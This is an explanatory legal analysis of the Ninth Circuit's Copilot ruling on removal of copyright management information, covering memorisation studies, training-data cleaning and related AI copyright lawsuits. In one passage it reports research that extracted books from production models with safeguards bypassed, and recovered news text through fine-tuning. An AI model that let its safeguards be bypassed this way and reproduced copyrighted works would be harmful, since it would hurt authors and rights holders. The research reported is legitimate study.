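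A program first looked for suggestions that shared a run of at least 60 "words" with the training code. Brackets and punctuation marks counted as words, and 60 words made up roughly six average lines. Code the user had already typed counted towards the 60. Only 473 suggestions met this threshold. The engineer who ran the study removed near-duplicates, which left 185. Of these, 144 were repetitive sequences, standard lists such as the prime numbers, or the obvious way of doing a common task. GitHub called the remaining 41 "recitations".

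That is about one suggestion in 11,000, or one recitation for every ten weeks of one person's use (95% confidence interval: seven to 13 weeks). Before the manual sorting, matches made up about 0.1% of suggestions. This is a tenth of the 1% figure that both sides quoted in court, probably because that figure includes shorter matches.

In all 41 recitations, the code appeared in at least ten different files, and in 35 it appeared in more than a hundred. The training software had used each file only once, so the repetition came from people copying code between projects. Copilot recited code mostly near the beginning of a file, when it had little context.

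This is consistent with Carlini's finding that longer prompts produce more memorised text, because a longer prompt has that effect only if it matches the training file. An ordinary user's file becomes less like anyone else's as it grows. When a tester types 22 lines from a known file, as one of the programmers did, each line makes the model more likely to continue that file.

The study supports the companies' argument that Copilot rarely copies code, and that when it does, the code is mostly already widespread. It provides weaker evidence about rare code like the programmers'. The trial found no recitations of rare code, but when a sample contains no examples of an event, statisticians commonly take three as the upper limit on the expected number. By that rule, Copilot could have recited rare code as often as once every 132 user weeks. If the 1.2 million people who used Copilot in June 2022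 had all worked like GitHub's staff, that could have meant as many as 9,000 recitations a week. The trial was too small to show whether the true number was near that limit or close to zero.

The method also missed some copying. Renaming a variable breaks a run of matching words, so a lightly modified copy could fall below the threshold. Ana's function has only about 20 "words" and would never have reached the manual stage. The engineer worked for GitHub, whose product was being tested, although GitHub published the matching passages so that other people could sort them differently. The results come from a 2021 model that GitHub has long since replaced, so they are weak evidence of how often Copilot recites code today.

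### What researchers can extract when they try

Researchers who set out to extract training text have recovered far more of it. Cooper describes how a team extracted all of *Harry Potter and the Sorcerer's Stone*, a book of more than 300 pages, from Llama 3.1 70B in one continuous run with only small differences. Llama is Meta's open-weight model, so anyone can download and study its weights.

Commercial models are harder to test because their makers keep the weights private and add safeguards. Ahmed, Cooper and colleagues (2026) tested four in *Extracting books from production language models*: Claude 3.7 Sonnet, GPT-4.1, Gemini 2.5 Pro and Grok 3. They scored each attempt by how much of a book the model reproduced in long, nearly exact blocks. With its safeguards bypassed, Claude 3.7 Sonnet reproduced some books almost entirely, scoring 95.8% on one. All four models are now out of date,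 but the result shows that safeguards can stop a commercial product from reciting a book even when its weights hold nearly all of it.

Javier Rando and Florian Tramèr had already found something similar with ChatGPT in 2024. They used OpenAI's public fine-tuning service, which lets customers train a model further on their own examples, and then recovered passages from *New York Times* articles. The passages came from OpenAI's earlier training, not from the researchers' examples. So when a tool stops producing licence text, as the programmers said Copilot did, its model may still have that text in its weights.

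These experiments are good evidence that language models can store long works, but they don't show how often Copilot reproduces stored code. They tested different models on books and news articles instead of code. A famous novel also appears online in many copies and quotations, while a small project's source file may exist in only one place. Cooper says that some models memorise enormous amounts of copyrighted text "in raw, not relative, numbers", so that text may still be a small part of the training data.

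Extraction experiments also don't show what an ordinary user would receive. Bypassing a chatbot's safeguards to get a novel out of it is different from accepting a suggestion halfway through a function. Evidence from ordinary use matters most for standing and damages, because it shows how often strangers receive an author's code. Extraction experiments are more useful for showing what the weights contain.

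Some of the evidence is also much weaker than it looks. *Alignment Whack-a-Mole* reported recovering up to 85–90% of a book from fine-tuned commercial models. Cooper wrote the 2026 paper because people involved in copyright lawsuits, or considering them, had asked about that study. The study divided each book into excerpts, had a model generate 100 passages for each excerpt, and counted any run of five words that also appeared anywhere in the book. For a book with 300 excerpts, that means searching 30,000 passages, about a hundred times as much text as the book itself.

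Ana's line shows why this is a problem. The model trained without her file has only a 2% chance of producing the line on one attempt, but its chance of producing it at least once in 100 attempts is 1 − 0.98¹⁰⁰, or about 87%. A researcher who counted the line as memorised if it appeared at least once in 100 attempts would usually be wrong about that model.

A second problem is that the prompts contained detailed summaries of the excerpts, which may have given away some of the wording. Cooper also criticises the study for lacking negative controls, which are tests that show how many matches turn up when memorisation can't be the cause. Cooper accepts that the longest matches, which run to hundreds of words, are genuine. Cooper co-wrote studies that use competing measures and so is not neutral, but the arithmetic supports the criticism.

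The same objection applies to the programmers' best example, the one exact match. Tests in a series often follow the same pattern, so a good model might have predicted the second test from the first, which was in the prompt. Running the same prompt on a model trained without the file would have helped show whether Copilot had memorised it.

### Does the model itself contain a copy?

If a model's weights hold a whole book, the weights may be a copy of the book under copyright law. Cooper and the law professor James Grimmelmann argue this in *The Files Are in the Computer* (2024). Under the Copyright Act, an object can be a copy even if people need "the aid of a machine or device" to read the work in it, so a hard drive with a novel on it is a copy of the novel. Cooper and Grimmelmann argue that the same is true of a model if someone can get the novel back out. On their account, a model may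 be a copy of the works it has memorised without being a copy of everything in its training data.

The objection that weights contain only statistical patterns isn't very convincing, because a compressed file also stores text as patterns from which a program can rebuild it. A better objection is that memorisation comes in degrees. A model that produces a page of a novel after a five-word prompt clearly holds that page. This is less clear for a model that needs most of the page in the prompt, or that succeeds once in a million attempts. A court would have to decide how much help from the prompt is too much, and the statute doesn't set a limit.

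Two European courts appeared to give opposite answers in November 2025. GEMA, a German society that collects royalties for songwriters and publishers, had sued OpenAI in the Munich Regional Court over the lyrics of nine songs. It argued that OpenAI's models had memorised the lyrics and, as CMS puts it, reproduced them "as a response to simple prompts". On November 11, the court held that OpenAI had infringed copyright both when its models memorised the lyrics and when its chatbot reproduced them, according to RTÉ's *German music body wins copyright case against OpenAI*.

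German law has an exception for text and data mining, which lets people copy works to analyse them by computer. According to Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer's *Munich court finds copyright infringement of song lyrics memorised by ChatGPT*, the court held that OpenAI could not rely on this exception because it does not cover memorising the lyrics or reproducing them.

A week earlier, the High Court in London had mostly rejected a claim by the photo agency Getty Images against Stability AI, which makes the image generator Stable Diffusion. Justice Joanna Smith wrote that the model "does not store any of those Copyright Works" and that its weights are "purely the product of the patterns and features" learned in training (quoted in European Audiovisual Observatory, 2026).

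The two rulings conflict less than they seem to, because the claimants made different arguments. Getty dropped its main claim about training during the trial after admitting that it had no evidence the training took place in the UK (Tobitt, 2025). It was left with a claim that Stability AI had imported an "infringing copy" into the country. William Fry's *Getty Images v Stability AI* notes that Getty never said the model stored its photographs. Getty argued that the model was an infringing copy because making the weights would have infringed copyright. Grünecker's *AI and Copyright Law* adds that Getty seems to have been unable to show clearly memorised output, which was central to GEMA's case.

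Both courts could therefore be right about the model each considered. Smith's description of the weights is still a poor general rule, since everything in a model's weights is a product of training, including any memorised text. The Ninth Circuit's reasoning has a similar weakness if read as a technical claim, because knowing that Copilot predicts code from patterns doesn't tell us whether those patterns include a particular file.

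Both disputes have moved to higher courts. OpenAI appealed, and the case summary *GEMA v. OpenAI* still listed the case as pending at the Munich Higher Regional Court in July 2026. MLex's *OpenAI appeal of German copyright ruling looks to focus on 'memorization' question* reports that the appeal may depend on whether memorisation counts as reproduction. The European Audiovisual Observatory noted that the Munich judges had mentioned a Hungarian case at the EU's Court of Justice that was expected to clarify the law.

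Getty received permission to appeal on December 16, 2025, according to Shepherd and Wedderburn's *Getty Images v Stability AI*. Getty argues that something can be an "infringing copy" even if it contains no copy. If the Court of Appeal agrees, Getty could win without a ruling on whether the weights store its photographs.

Neither case binds an American court, and both were about infringement, so they don't answer the question in *Doe* about removing CMI.

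### What another plaintiff could plead

As Miller recounts the Doe programmers' complaint, it did not include a claim that the model contained copies of their files with the notices still attached. Another plaintiff could try to fill that gap with evidence from an extraction test. Ana Example's lawyers might report that:

1. When they typed only `# csv_tidy.py`, the model produced her copyright notice, her licence line and then her code, for well over 50 tokens.
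2. A similar model, trained without her file, did not do this when they gave it the same prompt the same number of times.
3. In ordinary use, the tool suggests her function without the notice.

Few authors could pass this test, since models mainly memorise text that appears many times. Maintainers of popular libraries would have the best chance, because other programmers copy their files into thousands of projects, often with the header intact. A class action would also be difficult if each author had to show that the model had memorised their own file.

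If an author did pass the test, that would suggest that the weights held an earlier copy containing CMI. But the panel also requires that someone removed the CMI from that copy, and the test alone probably wouldn't show this. After the tool suggests Ana's function, her notice is still in the weights, so the company could say that the model had copied part of a stored file and left the rest in place. A search tool that returns a file without its header raises the same difficulty. But the search tool's operator chose which lines to send, whereas nobody at an AI company chooses the individual tokens that a model outputs.

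Ana would have a stronger claim if she could also show that the company had acted on the notices themselves, for example if its engineers noticed that the model was reproducing authors' names and trained it to stop, while leaving it able to reproduce the code. She could then point to a copy that had CMI, a deliberate change, and output that lacked the CMI as a result. The programmers made a similar allegation, that the companies had altered Copilot, but they had no evidence of how. A court might accept the change in Ana's example as removal, though the company would answer that training a model not to write a notice is different from deleting one.

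Extraction tests could also support the input theory, which another plaintiff remains free to raise. Licence text is among the most repeated text in public code, so a model trained on complete files should have memorised much of it. If a model can reproduce long, unusual functions but never writes a licence header, even at the top of an empty file, someone may have deleted the headers before training. The company might instead have trained the model not to write them, or a filter might be hiding them, so this would only be circumstantial evidence. According to CCIA, the panel left room for such evidence, and a judge might well accept it. The company's data-preparation scripts would show more directly whether the headers were deleted, but a plaintiff normally can't demand those until the claim has survived a motion to dismiss.

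A plaintiff with all this evidence would still have to prove the state of mind that Section 1202(b) requires. The evidence would more easily support a claim for copyright infringement. If a model's weights contain a copy of Ana's file, the company made that copy, and she wouldn't have to show that anyone removed her name. The company could still argue fair use.

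## What does the ruling change for other lawsuits against AI developers?

Miller's opinion binds every federal trial judge in the Ninth Circuit's nine western states, including California, where Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI are based and where many authors, artists and publishers have sued them. A federal judge there can no longer allow a Section 1202(b) claim just because a chatbot reproduced someone's work without a credit. The plaintiff must identify a copy that had the credit and give facts suggesting that someone removed it.

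Judges outside the Ninth Circuit can follow the ruling or disregard it. The input theory remains open everywhere, including California, and the best-known CMI claims against other AI developers depend at least partly on that theory.

### Where judges have to follow it

Miller's opinion is marked "For Publication," which makes it a precedent. Later three-judge panels of the Ninth Circuit must normally follow it unless Congress, the Supreme Court or a larger panel of Ninth Circuit judges changes the rule.

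The panel's decision on standing is also binding, and it helps plaintiffs. If a journalist types the start of one of their old articles into a chatbot and gets the rest back nearly word for word, they can cite the ruling when asking for an injunction, even without proof that the chatbot has ever given the article to anyone else.

A few older claims may come back. Some California judges had dismissed CMI claims because the plaintiff had no identical copy, and a judge can usually revise such an order until the case ends. A plaintiff with evidence that someone deleted a credit and then edited the work now has a good reason to ask the judge to reconsider.

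The ruling also does not address claims of false CMI under Section 1202(a), since the panel had none before it. Getty Images has long made that kind of complaint about Stability AI's image generator, which it says sometimes produces pictures with a garbled version of Getty's watermark. Getty's American suit is before a Judge Thompson, according to ChatGPTiseatingtheworld's *Map of Copyright Ltgn v. AI cs in United States* (2026).

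The Copilot ruling gives OpenAI a precedent in the Ninth Circuit, but it probably doesn't bind the judge handling most of the company's copyright cases. Hendrix (2026), in *Friends of the Court Flock to the OpenAI Copyright Fight*, explains that a dozen similar suits went to Judge Sidney Stein's court in Manhattan in April 2025. Federal judges in New York answer to the Second Circuit, so they can find the ruling persuasive but don't have to follow it. Some of the suits started in California, including *Tremblay*, one of the decisions behind the identicality requirement. The ruling probably doesn't bind Stein in those cases either, because a federal court that receives a case from another circuit generally applies its own circuit's reading of federal law.

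### *Concord v. Anthropic*

Anthropic cited the ruling in its defence the day after it came out. The music groups Universal, Concord and ABKCO had sued the company in 2023 over song lyrics. Their suit includes a claim that Anthropic removed CMI, which for a lyric can be the song's title, the songwriter's name or a copyright notice.

Judge Eumi Lee dismissed that claim in March 2025 but let the publishers amend it. The publishers had themselves alleged that Anthropic's chatbot, Claude, sometimes credits the lyrics it produces. In a passage that Bersh quotes, Lee wrote that this "arguably" undermined their theory that Anthropic removes CMI by design, because it suggested that the training process had not removed CMI "across the board". Bersh reasonably objects that a credit in the output doesn't show what happened during training. Claude could have learned who wrote a famous song from an encyclopaedia,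 even if someone had stripped the songwriter's name from every page of lyrics in the training data.

The amended claim was still in the case in 2026, when both sides asked Lee to decide much of the dispute without a trial. On March 23, the publishers asked her to rule that Anthropic had infringed the lyrics of 499 songs, both in training and in Claude's output, and that neither use was fair, according to PayAuthors' *Music publishers ask Judge Lee to rule that Anthropic infringed lyrics* (2026). Anthropic replied with its own motion on April 20, arguing that training on the lyrics was fair use and that users, not Anthropic, cause any lyrics to appear in the output, according to PayAuthors' *Anthropic asks for summary judgment against the music publishers* (2026).

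Anthropic also wants Lee to throw out the CMI claim. In its September 17 filing, described in PayAuthors' *Anthropic tells Judge Lee the Ninth Circuit's Doe v. GitHub ruling supports* (2026), the company told her that the Copilot decision bears on its DMCA arguments and offered to write a short brief about it. The publishers' own motion covers only infringement and fair use, so the best result they can get on CMI at this stage is for Lee to send the claim to trial.

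Lee heard arguments in San Jose on October 21 but did not rule that day, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Seeks Fair-Use Ruling on Claude's Training With Song Lyrics* (2026). The reported arguments were about fair use. The publishers' lawyer said Claude had received nearly 120,000 requests for synthetic lyrics over six months, and Lee asked how Claude's ability to write lyrics supported the claim that demand for the publishers' songs was under threat. Law360's *'I Can't Get An Answer'* reports that at a Friday hearing in late October, she called Anthropic's fair use arguments "slippery" and complained that she couldn't get clear answers about the categories of output at issue.

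Infringement law treats an exact lyric, a lyric with a few changed lines and a new song in the same style very differently. Those differences matter less for the CMI claim than they did a few months ago. Under Miller's test, Claude removes no CMI when it generates any of the three, provided it works the way the programmers said Copilot does.

That proviso leaves the publishers a narrow argument. The Copilot panel had only a complaint to consider, whereas Lee has evidence. If the evidence showed, for instance, that a separate program deletes songwriters' names after Claude has written them, the publishers could argue that their case is different. Without such evidence, Lee will probably reject any claim based only on missing credits in Claude's output.

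The judge in the music publishers' case against Anthropic would need another reason to reject a claim that the company stripped the credits from lyrics before training. Her 2025 remarks about the training process suggest that the publishers were at least partly making this claim. The Copilot ruling doesn't provide a reason to reject it, because the Ninth Circuit didn't rule on that theory.

Less money is also at stake in this CMI claim than in the programmers' original one. If the claim covers the same 499 songs and Lee counts one removal for each, the damages would be between about $1.2 million and $12.5 million. Infringement damages for those songs could reach about $15 million, or $75 million if the infringement was wilful. The programmers reached billions by counting every Copilot user, but a court has no obvious reason to count users when the claim is about training.

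A California judge dismissed another set of lyric claims in early November. According to Law360's *Anthropic And CEO Beat Lyric Infringement Claims, For Now*, music publishers had accused Anthropic and its chief executive, Dario Amodei, of taking lyrics from more than 20,000 songs, and they may amend their complaint. The dismissal alone is weak evidence about the Copilot ruling's influence, since a judge can dismiss a complaint like this for many reasons.

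### Does cleaning training data remove copyright information?

A web page contains menus, advertisements and cookie warnings that developers don't want a model to learn from. They often run an extraction tool, which guesses which part of the page is the main text and saves only that. An invented example:

```
# The page as downloaded
Home | News | Sport | Subscribe
Council votes to close library
By Ben Sample
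The council voted on Tuesday to close the town's only library.
(c) 2021 Example Gazette. All rights reserved.
```

# The text saved for training
The council voted on Tuesday to close the town's only library.
```

The Intercept and other news publishers accused OpenAI of using two extraction tools, Dragnet and Newspaper, to remove titles, authors' names and copyright notices from articles. All three count as copyright management information (CMI). The publishers could identify the tools because OpenAI had named both in its 2019 paper on GPT-2, an early language model.

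This kind of claim fits Miller's test much better than the claim about Copilot's output, because the developer took the training text from a copy of the page that had the notice on it. The developer could argue that the downloaded page still has its notice and that the extracted text is a new file that never had one. Courts will probably reject that argument, because it would let anyone avoid Section 1202(b)(1) by photocopying a book and cutting the author's name off the copy.

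A developer may do better by arguing that the notice didn't belong to the article. A similar argument helped the search engine in *Kelly v. Arriba Soft*, where the notices were outside the pictures. The byline directly above Ben Sample's article seems much more closely connected to it than those notices were to the pictures. A general notice at the foot of every page of a site is a harder case, especially if the page also has advertisements and articles from other publishers.

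The plaintiff must then show that the developer removed the CMI intentionally. That depends heavily on how the notice disappeared.

| What the developer does | Evidence of intentional removal |
|---|---|
| Trains on complete pages or files | None, because the notices are still there |
| Uses a tool that keeps only the main text | Weak alone, but stronger if engineers knew it dropped bylines and notices |
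| Deletes lines that appear in many documents | Weak, because the program treats a licence like any other repeated text |
| Deletes every line containing "copyright" or "©" | Strong |

The third method is common because repeated text wastes computing power and encourages memorisation. It would delete the MIT License from most of the files that contain it, even if nobody at the company had thought about licences. A plaintiff could argue that the developer must have noticed. *Stevens* left open whether such a side effect counts as intentional, so a judge in California could rule for either side.

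Internal messages could settle the point. If engineers compared two extraction tools and preferred one because the other left too many copyright notices in the text, they would have known about the notices and wanted them gone. But they might have had an ordinary reason, such as keeping a chatbot from ending its answers with "All rights reserved".

In Bersh's view, training itself removes CMI, so even a developer who trains on Ana Example's complete file would be removing it. She relies on scholars who describe training as taking works apart or scrambling them into associated data points.

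The Copilot ruling makes it harder to win on the argument that training removes CMI. Splitting a file into tokens leaves the notice in place above the code, and the model learns from both. Training doesn't change the file either, so the plaintiff would have trouble identifying a copy that lost its CMI. A model's ability to reproduce a copyright notice is also evidence against the theory that training always destroys notices. Plaintiffs would do better to focus on what happened to the files before training.

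### What infringement did the removal help?

A developer who deliberately deleted every notice broke the law only if the deletion had a foreseeable link to infringement. In a case about training data, that infringement could be the developer's own copying or later copying by the model's users.

The writers who sued in *Kadrey v. Meta* based their CMI claim on Meta's own copying, accusing the company of stripping CMI from pirated books so that its Llama models wouldn't print copyright notices and reveal what they were trained on. Judge Vince Chhabria let the claim proceed in March 2025, although he didn't find the inference about Meta's motive especially strong. That June he ruled that Meta's training was fair use on the evidence he had. Two days later he rejected the CMI claim as well, reasoning that Meta had no infringement to conceal because fair use isn't infringement.

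His reasoning is persuasive about training, but it applies less easily to users. A student could get two pages of a novel from a chatbot, with no copyright notice, and post them online believing they were free to use. The student might infringe the copyright even if the training had been lawful. A New Jersey court worried about this possibility in 2015, when it refused to let fair use defeat a CMI claim in *Murphy v. Millennium Radio Group*.

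The argument about users is difficult to prove under *Stevens*. The Eleventh Circuit, which covers Florida, Georgia and Alabama, followed that decision in *Victor Elias Photography v. Ice Portal* (2022), another case in which software had stripped metadata from photographs. The photographer lost there too, for lack of evidence that Ice Portal had reason to expect infringement.

Developers will also point out how rarely their products repeat training text. OpenAI's expert found 24 verbatim outputs in 20 million chats, or about one in 830,000, according to PayAuthors' *OpenAI opposes the news publishers' summary-judgment motion* (2026). The figure comes from a defence witness and may leave out lightly edited copies. Still, a judge who accepted anything like it would probably doubt that OpenAI expected missing bylines to cause much infringement by users.

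Plaintiffs may have another argument if the developer used pirated works. Judge William Alsup ruled in 2025 that Anthropic's training on books was fair use but that its central library of pirated copies was not, according to EconoTimes. A plaintiff might therefore argue that deleting notices helped to conceal the piracy, even if the training was lawful. But the plaintiff would have to explain who was deceived, because deleting a notice from a private training file hides nothing from outsiders unless the model would otherwise have repeated the notice.

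The law in New York's federal courts is somewhat friendlier to plaintiffs on intent. In *Mango v. BuzzFeed* (2020), the Second Circuit held that a defendant can violate Section 1202(b) by concealing its own infringement, so a plaintiff doesn't have to show that anyone else would infringe. That rule would not have helped the *Kadrey* authors, because Chhabria found no infringement by Meta. It could help the New York publishers if Stein decides that OpenAI's training was not fair use.

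Other judges don't have to follow Chhabria's decision because he is a trial judge. *Where US Courts Stand on AI Training* (Williams, 2026) reports that US courts had still not settled whether AI companies may train on copyrighted works in early November. According to Law360's *Meta AI Order Offers Novel Question For 9th Circ., Authors Say*, the 13 plaintiffs in *Kadrey* have asked Chhabria for permission to appeal his fair use ruling, arguing that judges have already disagreed on the question. If the Ninth Circuit reversed that ruling, his reason for rejecting the CMI claim would no longer hold, but the plaintiffs would still have to prove what Meta intended.

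In *Kadrey*, the fair use decision defeated the CMI claim, which suggests that Section 1202 won't make fair use decisions pointless, as Bersh feared. If Lee and Stein follow the same approach, a developer that wins on fair use will probably defeat most of the CMI claim too. If it loses, it will owe infringement damages regardless of the CMI claim, at least for works whose owners registered them in time.

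The input theory is therefore most valuable to people who never registered their works, including many open-source programmers and small news sites, which publish too much too quickly to register every article.

### The New York cases

A CMI claim about training can survive a motion to dismiss, as one did in *The Intercept v. OpenAI*. In February 2025 Judge Jed Rakoff let the publisher pursue its claim that OpenAI had removed CMI from the publisher's articles before training. He dismissed the publisher's claim under section 1202(b)(3), about distributing articles without CMI, and all of its claims against Microsoft.

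Stein ruled similarly two months later in *Daily News v. Microsoft*, a suit by a group of newspapers. He allowed their removal claim against OpenAI to proceed but dismissed their removal claim against Microsoft and their distribution claims. In the same opinion he dismissed a removal claim by *The New York Times*, which gave less detail in its complaint about how the CMI had disappeared. The difference suggests that naming an extraction tool helps a removal claim much more than alleging that training loses CMI in general.

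Stein allowed another claim of intentional removal in December 2025, this one by the digital publisher Ziff Davis, according to Barry Sookman's *Ziff Davis v OpenAI*. But in the same decision he rejected Ziff Davis's argument that ignoring a website's robots.txt file, which lists pages that automated programs should avoid, breaks the DMCA's separate rule against getting around technical protections.

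The New York rulings are compatible with the Ninth Circuit's. The judges allowed claims that OpenAI had removed CMI while preparing training data, a theory the Ninth Circuit declined to consider. They were much less receptive to claims about distribution. OpenAI can cite the Copilot case as further support on output, but it had already won most of what it needed on that issue in New York.

All three cases are well past the complaint stage. PayAuthors lists The Intercept, Daily News and Ziff Davis among the publishers whose motion for partial summary judgment OpenAI opposed on October 23, 2026. Fair use is the main issue. Hendrix reports that Stein accepted 56 friend-of-the-court briefs on November 6 and had not ruled as of November 11.

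The input theory can produce damages as large as those in the Copilot case without counting users, if there are enough works in the training data. Rijo (2026), in *OpenAI quotes 20 briefs, US government included, against New York Times*, puts the number of works the publishers are asserting at 10.8 million. If OpenAI had removed CMI from every one of them, and a court counted one violation for each, the minimum award under Section 1202 would be $27 billion. The surviving CMI claims don't cover all of those works, and the publishers would have to prove intent, so this is an upper bound on the minimum award and not a forecast.

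The most important appellate decision since September came on December 4, 2026, when the Second Circuit vacated the dismissal of *Raw Story v. OpenAI*. The publisher can now pursue its CMI claim over training data, as Raw Story (2026) announced. The decision doesn't conflict with the Copilot ruling, because it concerns standing to sue and not what counts as removal. Judges in New York will likely be the next to examine the input theory in detail, now that the case can proceed.

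### What new plaintiffs will have to plead

A Los Angeles 3D artist sued Meta in California, accusing it of removing CMI from art that it used to train AI. A federal judge dismissed the proposed class action in August 2026 but allowed an amended complaint, according to Law360's *Meta Staves Off 3D Artist's AI Training Suit, For Now*. The dismissal came a month before the Copilot ruling, so the judge could not have relied on that ruling. But any amended complaint has to include the facts about removal that Miller's opinion now requires.

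For a claim about training data, those facts would include:

1. a particular copy of the plaintiff's work that had CMI and that the developer collected;
2. the tool or script that removed the CMI, or at least evidence from which a judge could infer that one did;
3. a reason to think the developer knew what the tool was doing;
4. the infringement that the removal would help or hide.

The second item will often be the hardest. The news publishers could name OpenAI's tools because the company had described them in a paper. Developers now publish much less about their training data, and a plaintiff normally can't demand internal documents this early. An artist may know that Meta trained on a picture but have no way to learn what happened to its signature or metadata. A strict reading of Miller's rule could therefore protect the companies that disclose the least, which is a drawback of deciding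 these cases on the complaint. Judges can reduce this problem by accepting circumstantial evidence, as the panel said they may.

*Top Noteworthy Copyright Stories from November 2026* (Harfield, 2026) reports eight new suits against AI companies that month. Plaintiffs who want to bring CMI claims and can choose where to sue now have good reasons to prefer New York and to include the training claim in their first complaint.

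The last column of the table contains predictions. They follow from the reasoning above, and no judge in these cases has endorsed them.

| Case | Court | Main CMI theory | Latest status | Likely effect of the Copilot ruling |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| *Concord v. Anthropic* | Federal trial court, Northern California | Training and output | Lee heard the motions on October 21, 2026, and did not rule that day | Defeats the output part, but not the training part |
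| *Kadrey v. Meta* | Federal trial court, Northern California | Training | Meta defeated the CMI claim in 2025; the authors have asked to appeal the fair use ruling | Little, because the result depends on fair use |
| 3D artist's suit against Meta | Federal trial court, California | Training | A judge dismissed it in August 2026 and allowed an amended complaint | The artist must describe how Meta removed the CMI |
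| *The Intercept v. OpenAI* | Federal trial court, New York | Training | The removal claim survived in February 2025; motions on fair use were pending in November 2026 | Little, because the ruling isn't binding and concerns output |
| *Daily News v. Microsoft* | Federal trial court, New York | Training | The removal claim against OpenAI survived in April 2025; motions on fair use were pending in November 2026 | Makes it harder to revive the distribution claims |
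| Ziff Davis's suit against OpenAI | Federal trial court, New York | Training | The removal claim survived in December 2025; motions on fair use were pending in November 2026 | Little, for the same reasons as in *The Intercept* |
| *Raw Story v. OpenAI* | Second Circuit | Training | The court vacated the dismissal on December 4, 2026 | Little on standing; OpenAI may cite it later on the meaning of "remove" |

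## Can the programmers still enforce their licences in court?

The Ninth Circuit's ruling ended only the DMCA claim, so the programmers can still try to enforce their licences as contracts. They had 14 days after September 16, 2026, to ask for a rehearing, and they have until December 15 to ask the Supreme Court to take the case, unless a justice extends the deadline. By early December, no news report or case tracker seems to have mentioned either petition, or a new schedule from Judge Tigar for the contract claims. The programmers could also wait until the whole case ends to ask for Supreme Court review, because the Court can still review this kind of early ruling then.

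The contract claims stayed with Tigar during the appeal, but he might not keep them. In January 2024 the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California based its power to hear the state-law claims on supplemental jurisdiction, which lets a federal court hear such claims alongside a related federal one. The federal claim is now gone, so Tigar could dismiss the contract claims and leave the programmers to refile them in state court. A federal law on large class actions might give him another basis for keeping them.

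### The two promises

The programmers argue that each open-source licence is a contract in which users promise to give credit in return for the code. They allege that Copilot violates the licence when it supplies the code without credit.

In its first motion to dismiss this claim, GitHub argued that the programmers had not specified which provisions it breached and had not plausibly alleged a breach "based on an output theory", according to the motion's headings as reposted in HackerNoon's *Doe vs GitHub*. Tigar let the claim proceed in 2023 and again in 2024, but neither ruling established that Copilot's output breaches a licence.

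The other claim is that GitHub sells users' code through Copilot subscriptions, although its terms of service give it no right to sell. GitHub did not challenge this claim in 2024, so the fact that it survived does not show that it is strong.

The claim about selling code looks like the weaker one. The clause withholds a right to sell, which is not quite a promise never to sell, and subscribers pay for a tool that writes code, most of which doesn't match anyone's file. GitHub could also point out that the MIT License lets anyone sell copies, but if it relies on that licence to defend the sale, it will struggle to argue that the licence's attribution duty doesn't bind it.

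### Did the companies agree to the licences?

Lawyers for the Free Software Foundation long described the GPL as a permission, which one side can give alone, and not a contract, which needs both sides to agree. A farmer might similarly let a neighbour cross a field as long as the neighbour shuts the gate. A neighbour who leaves it open may be trespassing without having broken any promise. On this view, a programmer whose licence someone ignores should sue for copyright infringement, which is the equivalent of trespass.

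American courts have been willing to treat open-source licences as contracts too. In *Artifex v. Hancom* (2017), a California federal judge allowed a contract claim under the GPL against a company that had built Ghostscript, a program for handling PDF files, into its office software. The company had said publicly that it used Ghostscript under the GPL, so it was hard for it to deny having accepted the terms.

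GitHub's former chief executive said of Copilot that training on public code is fair use. Someone who makes fair use of a work needs no licence and so has no reason to accept one. Version 3 of the GPL, which Doe 2 used, expressly recognises fair use rights and doesn't require anyone to accept it merely to receive or run a program. Even if fair use is a defence only to infringement, as the programmers argue, the companies can still use it to explain why they never made a contract. GitHub can add that its users separately permitted it to analyse their code under the terms of service.

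The companies could use the programmers' own complaint against them. In it, the programmers alleged that the companies "were not licensed" to create derivative works from the code, and Tigar quoted this in January 2024 to show that their claim for unjust enrichment was really about copyright. The companies could now argue that they can't have breached a licence they didn't have. The programmers' best reply is that the companies knew the terms and took the code anyway, and that a person can accept an offer by acting on it.

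### Promises and conditions

The leading American case on attribution in open-source licences is *Jacobsen v. Katzer* (2008), about software for model trains. Robert Jacobsen managed a project that published its code under the Artistic License. Matthew Katzer's company copied some of the project's files into a commercial product and left out the authors' names, the copyright notices and any reference to the licence.

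The trial judge thought Katzer had at most broken a promise, which would leave Jacobsen with a contract claim and little chance of a quick injunction. The Federal Circuit disagreed because the licence allowed copying "provided that" users met its terms, and under California law those words normally create a condition. Someone who copies without meeting a condition has no permission and may be infringing copyright. The court also recognised that authors who charge nothing can still gain from attribution, for example through a better reputation or more users.

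*Jacobsen* helps open-source programmers in general, but it is less helpful to the Doe programmers, who never claimed infringement. The MIT License also makes its permission "subject to" conditions. Miller also calls attribution a condition when describing open-source licences, though only as background. If attribution is only a condition, the companies can argue that failing to provide it infringes copyright but does not breach a contract. Tigar told OpenAI in 2024 that the owner may choose between the two claims, which fits a licence that creates both a condition and a promise. The companies can challenge that answer on appeal after a final judgment.

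When Jacobsen's case went back to the trial court, the judge again refused a preliminary injunction because Jacobsen had not shown enough evidence of real harm. Katzer settled in 2010 and agreed to pay $100,000.

### Which acts do the licences cover?

A programmer who can prove a contract still has to show that Copilot's makers did something the contract covers. The makers copied the code to train a model, and Copilot then suggests code to users, some of whom publish it.

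Training is the hardest of these to challenge. Version 3 of the GPL lets people make and run copies without conditions, as long as they don't pass them on to others and their licence is otherwise still in force. OpenAI could therefore copy a GPL program onto its own computers and train on it without having to give anyone a notice. The MIT License requires a notice in "all copies", which might include private ones, but a training copy that keeps its header complies. The programmers' lawyer was probably right to concede in 2023 that training might not breach an attribution condition.

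The programmers have a stronger claim over Copilot's suggestions. The GPL's duties apply to anyone who passes on a copy, and Copilot does so when it sends a user several screens of GPL code. It shouldn't matter that a model produced the copy, because the licence covers copies made by any means. The companies would answer that a few lines from a large project are not a "substantial portion" of it under the MIT License. Ana Example's file contains a single function, so a suggestion that reproduces it copies the whole file, but the same two lines from a 50,000-line library would probably not be a substantial portion.

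A user who then publishes the code may also be breaching the licence, usually without knowing it. An author could sue that user, but few would want to sue a stranger who had relied on Copilot in good faith.

### Does copyright law displace the contract claim?

The contract claims could face the same preemption objection that defeated several of the programmers' other state-law claims. To survive, the contract claims need an extra element that the rights under copyright don't cover.

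US copyright law gives a right to be named only to the makers of certain works of visual art, not to programmers. A programmer who enforces a promise of attribution therefore seems to be asking for something copyright doesn't provide.

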